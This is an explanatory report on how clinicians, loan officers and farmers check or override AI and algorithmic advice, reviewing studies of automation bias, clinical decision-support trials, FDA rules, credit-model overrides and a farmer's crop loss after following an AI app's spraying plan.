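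Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. The 20-point gap between the two groups in the second experiment supports this. But the physicians also rated the useless drug at 47 for patients the AI predicted would benefit less. Much of that mistake probably has little to do with AI, because people commonly credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway.

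The physicians also had no medical history, no previous knowledge of the disease and no information on whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been sensible in those circumstances. The experiments therefore show that seeing outcomes may not be enough for doctors to correct a false label, but they don't show how often doctors would miss a false label for a disease they know.

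### How much damage does wrong advice do?

An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, produced the most alarming figures. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly with a correct suggestion | Graded correctly with a wrong suggestion |
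|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used no real AI, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. Part of each drop comes from losing the help of right advice, and the rest comes from being misled by wrong advice.

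Sánchez also describes a small experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is a form of automation bias in which people overlook what the system fails to flag. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the figures are not an estimate of how many cancers screening programmes miss.

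Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

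If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Every physician had taken the course, so the experiment can't show whether training reduces the harm. No physician worked without AI, so again we can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. The study of clinicians and heat maps gives better evidence on that point, because biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy well below what it was without AI.

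Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. An earlier experiment supports them. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not change their diagnostic accuracy.

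The same experiment found large differences between individuals. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected all of it. Among doctors in emergency and internal medicine, who read fewer X-rays, the shares were 42% and 17%. Each physician received only two pieces of wrong advice, so luck partly determined who fell into each group.

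"Automation bias" may be a misleading name, because people also rely too much on human advice. That similarity is less reassuring for a hospital, because a faulty AI can repeat the same mistake on every scan, before any doctor has formed an opinion. A mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask, usually after they have looked at the case themselves.

Harm was less common among specialists using a working AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. A wrong estimate can matter because a genetic test may miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI two weeks later. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off followed the AI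 to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one.

By that count, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good to decisions at the cut-off. It still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. With the time limit, the estimates in overturned judgments were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it, but overturned judgments were no more frequent.

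The 7% figure is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Experts therefore gave way more than 7% of the time when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. However, no group repeated the task without AI. Estimates of this kind vary a lot, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

### When most alerts are false

Clinicians who get too many false alarms start to ignore them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. The sepsis model mentioned earlier, which the software company Epic sold to hundreds of US hospitals, could cause this. Sánchez reports that when outsiders tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct. It detected 33% of sepsis cases and correctly cleared 83% of patients without sepsis.

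Those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and flag about 159 patients who did not have it. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right seven times out of eight, but would miss the 22 patients the model had correctly flagged. Relying on the absence of an alert would also be a mistake, because 5.4% of the patients without one (44 of 819) had sepsis, not much lower than the 6.6% among all patients.

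Reading such alerts more carefully would not fix this, because the doctor still has to examine nearly everyone. These figures describe the original model, which Epic has since revised.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, used software to check its clinicians' work, reversing the usual roles. Its tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to the language model GPT-4o, which comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present.

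In the first version, the clinician had to press a button for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The reviewers judged that almost all of the advice fitted local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in response to it in 62% of cases. In 362 consultations, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. Under-use was therefore a bigger problem than over-use, at least by number of cases. In a separate study, some clinicians said they lost confidence when the advice didn't suit local conditions. The AI once misread "FGC", a note meaning "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

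Advice that the reviewers considered harmful was rarer, appearing in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians acted on 58% of it, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages may not be comparable, so the gap does not necessarily mean that clinicians failed to tell good advice from bad. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, most involved the AI failing to object to something the clinician had already written. Clinicians could follow that sort of advice by leaving their plan unchanged, whereas following good advice meant admitting a mistake and changing the plan. Follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result.

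A later version ran automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

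*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an OpenAI and Penda study of 39,849 visits, reported that clinicians who had the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

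| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the estimated odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics, one of which treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in failures. The confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, and corresponds to a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. One of them told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about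 139,000 people.

The officers who had the AI wrote better notes. Independent physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

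The trial also found more evidence of under-use. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed all of it in 19.5% of cases, part of it in 57.3% and none in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Officers ignored only 232 alerts completely, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses followed some or all of the advice. In most of these cases, the officer had probably left out something important. A system that measured only whether clinicians responded to an alert would count these cases as successes.

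### Where assistance improves results

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from tasks in which software points to something a clinician can check. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76), which suggests that radiologists using it did not miss more cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated unnecessarily.

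In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI prompts raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, though any later loss of clinicians' unaided skill would have to be weighed against this gain. At four stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries and alerted the team brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes.

These trials compare AI-assisted clinicians with ordinary practice, so they don't show that the clinicians are good at catching the AI's errors or that the human check adds anything. One eye-disease system that worked without a specialist reviewing each image detected 87.2% of diabetic retinopathy cases and cleared 90.7% of people without it.

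Results for open-ended diagnosis are less encouraging. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have gained so little because some prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test these explanations.

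Sánchez proposes that the effort of checking explains the difference. A doctor can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that explanations help when they give people something to verify. But it can't be the full explanation, because the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the mammograms in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions.

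### What US rules require clinicians to be able to check

US law makes a clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of the test for whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress created an exemption in 2016 for some decision-support software. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) set out, the software must meet four criteria:

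1. Its purpose is not to analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

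The FDA changed its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026. It replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January, then issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA now more explicitly allows exempt software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

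The first criterion excludes software that reads mammograms, tissue images or heart sounds, even if a doctor could check it well. A tool that comments on typed notes, as AI Consult does, might qualify, but it would have to give the clinician enough information to judge its advice. The National Law Review describes this as relevant information about the patient and other knowns and unknowns. A clinician can check a heart rate or a missing test result with the patient.

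But the fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable, so software could meet it even if clinicians who see six patients an hour never reviewed anything. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had other diagnostic resources, 75 minutes for six cases and training in how to question AI, and the planted errors still misled them. Allowing software to give a single recommendation probably also makes independent review harder, because a clinician who sees only one diagnosis has to think of the alternatives without help.

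## When do loan officers improve on a credit model?

A loan officer, like a clinician, can ask people for information the software lacks. At the Chinese small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied, customers apply through an app, a website or a branch, and a *customer officer* helps them fill in the forms. A model combines their answers with more than 20,000 other variables, from sources such as the national credit registry and records of personal spending. It recommends approval or refusal, along with a loan amount, interest rate and term.

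The lender assigns each application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer makes the final decision, sets the terms, and must record the reasons and any new information. An approved borrower gets a credit line and draws on it four times on average. If a payment is more than 10 days late, the lender treats the loan as in default. The customer officer then tries to agree on a new repayment schedule with the borrower. If that fails, debt collectors may visit the borrower or pressure relatives before the lender goes to court. The lender usually gets back at least the principal.

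### Mistakes that nobody sees

Lenders find out when a borrower they approved can't repay, but they usually never find out that an applicant they refused would have repaid, because refused applicants have no repayment record. As a result, neither loan officers nor models trained on past loans can learn from mistaken refusals.

Overrides give officers the same lopsided feedback. Officers who approve an applicant the model refused can later see whether the loan was repaid. But if they refuse someone the model approved, there is no loan to observe, so they could turn away good customers for ten years without seeing a single mistake.

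Suppose two officers each review 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 800 | 600 |
| Defaults | 40 (5%) | 24 (4%) |
| Good applicants refused | 140 | 324 |

Officer B has refused more than twice as many good customers as Officer A, though B's lower default rate makes B look more careful. If each repaid loan earns 1,000 and each default costs 5,000, A's loans make 560,000 and B's make 456,000. A lender that assigns applications at random could compare these totals and suspect that B is too strict, but it couldn't tell which of the 400 people B refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses and accept some extra defaults.

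### A lender that brought officers back

The Chinese lender relied on human officers from 2016 to 2020 and on its model alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then hired experienced officers from other institutions to make the final decisions. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset high risks with higher rates. Competition was also pushing the lender to serve a broader set of small businesses, for which soft information presumably mattered more.

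Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with the profit the lender would have made on the AI's terms. They defined profit as the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent.

In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that under the AI's limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid on the same schedule. On that assumption, the lender would have made 3,491 yuan at the AI's higher rate, so the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

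The average profit across all loans was 13,153 yuan under the officers' terms and 12,109 yuan under the AI's. Results varied widely, and officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

The officers earned more mainly by lending more. Their credit limits averaged 27% higher than the AI's, but their profits were only 9% higher. In the worked example, the AI's terms would have earned about 7 yuan for every 100 lent, compared with 6 under the officer's. A lender with money to spare would prefer the officer's terms, while one that is short of funds might do better by making smaller loans to more people.

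The comparison also assumes that each borrower is as likely to default under the AI's terms as under the officer's, an assumption Miao Liu objects to in a discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper. If an officer doubles a loan and the larger repayments cause the borrower to default, the calculation assumes the borrower would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan. It therefore leaves out much of the damage done by the worst kind of override.

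The assumption is even stranger for the 61% of loans that the AI had recommended refusing. For these, Chen and colleagues assume that the lender would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate, and that this hypothetical borrower would have repaid or failed to repay exactly as the real one did.

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the roughly one in six loans that had defaulted, and most of their findings on when officers do better or worse held up. That is reassuring about ordinary loans, but the repeat analysis excludes the cases Liu is worried about, so the officers' average advantage is uncertain.

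### Soft information, personal ties and tired officers

Chen and colleagues measured soft information using the officers' written comments. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of them by topic, and a language model trained on those examples sorted the rest. One officer noted that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayment. Another wrote that a borrower expected a legal dispute to end within two months.

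The table shows how the officers' contribution to profit differed when a loan had a particular feature.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in yuan per 100,000 lent |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes family support | 12.7% | +460 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Officer's comment is unusually long | 25.3% | +366 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +219 |
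| Officer notes business prospects | 14.1% | +215 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1,465 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −998 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41.1% | −700 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 12.6% | −596 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −481 |
| Approval falls just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −385 |
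| Approval falls in a peak hour | 25.6% | −233 |

Loan officers did better when they recorded soft information and worse when they had a personal tie to the borrower or were under pressure to approve more loans. The lender created some of this pressure by putting up a large screen that showed each loan officer's progress. Remote areas matter because loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they aren't misrepresenting applicants, and loan officers probably make long trips less often.

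The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker. Chen and colleagues infer aversion when officers add less value on borrowers who have loans elsewhere, because the AI should be better at such complicated cases. But officers might be bad at judging these borrowers even if they respect the AI. Chen and colleagues also treat requests for documents that the AI has already processed as a sign of aversion, although an officer might catch an error this way, for example by asking for bank statements to check a suspicious late payment. The effect of these requests was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis included all the features together.

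The holiday and peak-hour results are consistent with fatigue, but the differences are small. All the features in the table, together with controls for the month, the industry and the officer, account for only about 3% of the variation in how much officers added, so a manager could not use them to predict which overrides would help.

The sample also contains only approved loans, because Chinese privacy rules don't let the company keep data on applicants it refuses. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse anyone the AI has approved. If so, the average comparison is missing little, because the officer and the AI agreed on the other refusals. In a discussion of Chen and colleagues, Liu suggests asking the company what share of AI-approved applicants the officers refused. In Liu's view, the concern is small if the share is below 5%, but the findings would need stronger caveats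 if it is 20–30%.

The missing refusals probably make soft information look more useful than it is. An officer who hears something encouraging approves the loan and records what they heard, while one who hears something alarming may refuse, and the case is left out of the data. The study therefore can't test whether soft information helps officers turn down the right applicants, such as a shopkeeper with healthy accounts whose biggest customer is about to leave.

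### What officers are paid for

Until July 2024, the lender evaluated officers mostly on how many loans they approved. It then began giving equal weight to the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months.

In the example of officers A and B, a loan is worth making to the lender only if the risk of default is below one in six. An officer who earns a bonus of 100 per approval and loses nothing on defaults gains by approving everyone. If the lender also deducts 600 for each default, the officer breaks even at a risk of one in six (100 − 600/6 = 0), the same point as the lender. An officer who fears blame may still refuse too many people, because the lender sees defaults but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

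Chen and colleagues found that after the change, notes about family support were associated with an extra 787 yuan per 100,000 lent, up from 204 in the first half of the year. The loss on borrowers from the officer's own province shrank from 1,569 to 306 yuan. But the loss in peak hours grew from almost nothing to 603 yuan, and the loss on borrowers with other loans rose from 1,324 to 1,718. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers worked harder on each decision, which tired them more, and relied less on the AI.

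This is plausible, but every officer came under the new policy at once, so there was no comparison group. At about the same time, the lender separated the loan officers' department from the one that brings in applications, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve. The study also excludes loans with draws that had not yet matured, which probably removed more of the later loans.

### Do the model's reasons help officers choose their overrides?

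Tian Lu and colleagues have run field experiments with lenders to find out when officers add to a model that is already good. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Yingjie Zhang worked with a large Asian microloan company. Some officers saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, and visits to places such as malls and hospitals. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates:

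| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Officers, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Officers with the extra facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the extra facts | 5.2% |
| Officers with the extra facts, AI advice and the AI's reasons | 3.1% |

Officers improved on the AI only when they had both the extra facts and the AI's reasons. The improvement is large, but a default rate doesn't measure how many good applicants a lender refused, as officers A and B showed.

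The officers also reduced a gender gap. The AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. Lu attributes the correction to officers thinking harder about the case. Two opposite biases may instead have partly cancelled out, because Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that human evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one, so relying on officers to notice unfairness would be risky.

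*The Power of Disagreement*, by Lu, Hongchang Wang and Zhang, examines overrides more closely. Officers judged each application themselves, saw the algorithm's recommendation and then made a final decision. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. The final decisions were better than those of the officers alone or the algorithm alone. According to Lu's overview of this research, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, both approvals and refusals were more often right, so the officers were not just refusing more people.

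Showing officers the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working together when they had rich information and reduced it when they had little. In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the reasons made officers' overrides more selective but not much more frequent. Suppose, hypothetically, that an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 applications right and officers override it 40 times. If 15 overrides fix errors and 25 introduce new ones, the number of correct decisions falls to 890. If 30 fix errors and 10 introduce new ones, it rises to 920.

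The gains came mostly from cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. For instance, the algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors. Officers were more likely to override it in such cases, and more likely to be right when they did. Disagreeing only because they weighed the facts differently did not improve decisions, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

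According to Lu, the officers mostly prevented wrongful refusals without approving significantly more people who later defaulted. This is encouraging for applicants, who rarely get another chance to show that a refusal was a mistake.

These results favour explanations more than most of the experiments with clinicians and online participants did. The officers were professionals, and those with rich information had facts to compare with the algorithm's reasons. Officers with limited information had less to check the reasons against, which may be why seeing the reasons did harm. Forming a first opinion can't explain the difference, because every officer in the experiment formed one, and doing so didn't protect the doctors who listened to heart sounds.

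### Why other studies found that machines do better

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The lenders were 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They subscribed to a platform whose neural network estimates how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit. In November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect their "expertise and private information".

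The suppliers with the slider did not lend more overall. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers the model rated as riskier. Their customers still went on to pay better and have better credit scores than the other suppliers' customers. The gain came only from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The extra freedom made no detectable difference for other private firms or public companies, probably because the model already reflected whatever the suppliers knew about them.

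The experiment lasted only a few months. It also compared more discretion with less, because the suppliers without a slider could already depart somewhat from the recommendations. Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

People did worse than machines at underwriting car loans in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020). According to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*, the experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 US states. Machine-underwritten loans had higher interest rates but a 6.8% lower incidence of default. The gap was widest for complex loans and for those where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

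The two studies gave people different jobs. In the car-loan study, people competed with a machine at the whole task, including processing a lot of hard data. Liu's earlier study of a small-business lender, summarised by Chen and colleagues, found that people are bad at this, using fewer facts than a model does and giving too much weight to the most striking ones. In Costello and colleagues' study, suppliers could leave the hard data to the model and adjust its answer where they knew more. A supplier that has sold to a small firm for years may know things that no database contains, while a car-loan underwriter probably knows little beyond the file.

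Incentives explain much of the rest. According to Chen and colleagues' account of the car-loan study, human underwriters had a reason to set rates too low because lenders were competing for each loan. Costello and colleagues found something similar among suppliers. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but also won more future orders. A supplier might find this worthwhile because it also makes money on the goods, while a car lender that underprices risk to win a loan has no such compensation.

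The studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. Loan officers improve on the model when they have information it lacks and bear some of the consequences of being wrong. They do badly when files are complicated and full of hard data, or when they are rewarded for closing deals.

### What reviewers can do in a German bank

For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts about German consumer lending, ten of whom worked for lenders. The software they describe follows rules set by the bank's managers and shows its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software gives no clear answer, so a risk analyst reviews the application.

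The analysts can consider additional criteria and decide largely independently of the software. Front-desk advisers have less discretion, but several described starting a manual process when the software couldn't account for the relevant facts. One case involved parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. In another, the software classed a man as having no income, although he had accepted severance pay that would comfortably last the ten months until his pension began.

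The case of the man with severance pay also shows a weakness of the yellow light. It brings in an analyst when the software is uncertain, but the software may be confident and wrong when it records no income. To catch such cases, a bank also needs an adviser who notices the problem and is free to go around the system.

The same freedom can hurt applicants. One adviser described colleagues who turn down a sound business because the bank once had a default in that sector. An officer's pay also matters. Züger and colleagues expect staff whose promotion depends on accurate forecasts to be more cautious than those judged on the volume they lend. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may also be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

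Many staff misunderstood the system they were supervising. Some advisers called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and even some experts greatly overestimated its abilities. This misunderstanding could lead an adviser to trust a red light that appeared only because a form had no box for severance pay.

The interviews don't show how often staff override the software or how often they are right to do so. Experienced bankers also have a reason to stress the value of experience. But their examples fit the field studies, because in both the parental-leave and severance cases a person supplied a fact that the software lacked.

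Online applications may make such facts harder to supply, since many forms have no space for free text. Adding a text box would help, but applicants can now ask a language model to fill it in. Lu's overview describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The share written using language models ranged from none to 75%. When the share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. When it was 60–75%, the applications read so alike that the evaluators put in less effort and became more cautious, yet the loans they approved performed worse.

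## How do farmers oversee automated advice and automated growing systems?

A farmer who sprays a whole field on a computer's advice can't tell whether the spraying was needed, because no unsprayed crop is left for comparison. A loan officer similarly never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But the farmer can get a comparison by leaving just one strip unsprayed.

Much farm software only advises farmers, for example on when to spray wheat, how much fertiliser to spread, when to irrigate or which cow to examine. But greenhouse controllers, automatic irrigation valves and field robots act by themselves.

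### What can a farmer check, and when?

Farmers can check many outputs against something they can see or measure, but the results of acting on them may take much longer to appear. These are typical examples:

| System's output | What the farmer can check first | When the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Spray this herbicide | Whether the label lists the crop | Days to weeks |
| Add nitrogen fertiliser | Leaf colour, a soil test | Weeks, or at harvest |
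| Water tonight | How damp the soil is around the roots | Days |
| This cow may have an udder infection | The udder and the milk | Hours to days |
| Keep the greenhouse at 21 °C | A thermometer | Minutes for the air, weeks for the crop |

Farmers mostly check the facts behind the advice. A farmer can see that leaves are yellow, but not whether 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare is better than 60. Forecasts are even harder to check, because a tool that predicts fungal disease is most useful before the leaves have any spots for the farmer to see.

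The delay between a decision and its effect on the crop is a problem for automated systems too. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019) note in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* that a crop's responses to its climate take from less than a second (photosynthesis) to weeks (harvest weight). A controller can therefore hold the temperature exactly at the wrong target, and the grower may not find out for a month.

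Weather makes it hard to judge a grower's decision by its result. Hemming and colleagues explain that a grower who expects sunshine can leave more fruit on the plants, but if the weather stays dull, the plants drop some of it. The decision may still have been the best one given the forecast. A bad decision can also look good after a sunny month.

Suppose a tool's advice adds 0.3 tonnes of wheat per hectare on average, but yields vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. A farmer compares *n* years with the tool to *n* years without it. For the gain to be twice the standard error of the difference,

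n = 2 × (2 × 1 / 0.3)² ≈ 89

In an invented example, a farmer who compares years of following a tool's advice with years of farming the usual way would need 89 years of each to tell whether the tool helps. If the farmer instead follows the advice on one strip and farms the next strip the usual way, both strips get the same weather. If the difference between them then varies by only 0.3 tonnes from year to year, four seasons are enough. This is why a farmer's general impression that a tool "works" is weak evidence, even after ten years.

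### How a farmer lost 150 mu of sesame

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu in Chuzhou, eastern China, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. He sprayed what it recommended, and 150 mu (10 hectares, or 25 acres) of seedlings died. A reporter from Litchi News read the chat log, according to 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV also covered the story, according to 潇湘晨报's *大爷听AI洒农药150亩苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

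The app had produced a complete plan for aerial spraying with two weedkillers and two insecticides. One weedkiller was fomesafen, which local dealers said was for soybean fields and must not be sprayed on sesame. An agricultural technician said some other crops tolerate it if the farmer aims it at the weeds, but spraying a whole field would kill the crop. Wu saw the damage the next day. When he challenged the app, it named fomesafen as the cause.

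Wu had used the app for more than a year. He doubted it at first, but its answers on pesticides and fertiliser seemed good, and he gradually came to follow it completely. This is a natural response to a system that rarely seems to fail. However, he probably got much less feedback on most of its earlier advice than he did this time, because slightly too much fertiliser doesn't kill a crop overnight.

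Small print at the top of the chat warned that AI output might be wrong and that users should verify it, but Wu said he had never noticed it. The warning would not have helped him decide which answers to check, because it appeared above good and bad answers alike. A note that fomesafen is meant for soybeans would have been much more useful.

Wu could have caught the error without understanding anything about the AI, by asking a dealer about each product. Spraying a single mu first would also have revealed the problem, because the damage appeared within a day, and would have risked less than 1% of the crop. A trial strip is less useful for damage that appears slowly, since the right time to spray the rest of the field may pass while the farmer waits.

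This is one farmer's loss, and it says nothing about how often such advice is wrong or how often farmers notice in time.

### Do farmers trust software too little?

Surveys suggest that many farmers have the opposite attitude to Wu's. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, asked a representative sample of 250 German farmers about advice on spraying wheat against fungus. Most valued an AI tool as much as a human adviser only if it performed 11–30% better. If the two performed equally well, the AI had to be 21–56% cheaper.

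An earlier conference paper on the survey, *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (2025), describes the method. Each farmer saw three pairs of hypothetical offers and set a price for the advice. The researchers told farmers that the adviser and the tool needed the same data and took the same time. They also stated the adviser's and the tool's past success rates, each 85%, 90% or 95%. Advice counted as successful if it had left the farm better off than its previous practice.

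The biggest lead any farmer saw was therefore 95% against 85%, or about 12% in relative terms. Most of the 11–30% range must come from extending a statistical trend beyond the choices farmers made. The range also can't be taken literally as a standard. If an adviser succeeds 90% of the time, a tool that is 11% better would have to succeed 99.9% of the time, and one that is 30% better would have to succeed 117% of the time, which is impossible.

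This looks like algorithm aversion, but the farmers may also have doubted the success rates, which are very hard to verify on a farm. An adviser who makes one recommendation a season and succeeds 85% of the time has a 54% chance of failing no more than once in ten years, so a farmer could easily mistake that adviser for one who succeeds 95% of the time.

Crop advisers, who are often intermediaries between the software and the farmer, seem reluctant to pay for accuracy. In Zia, Gardezi and colleagues' *Harnessing discrete choice experiments to elicit preferred configurations of trustworthy AI* (2026), 771 certified advisers in North America each chose five times between three hypothetical AI tools and no tool.

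| Option | Cost per acre per year | Accuracy | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest tool | $0–4 | 70–80% | 45% |
| Mid-priced tool | $10–30 | 85% | 19% |
| Most expensive tool | $60–80 | 90–99% | 10% |
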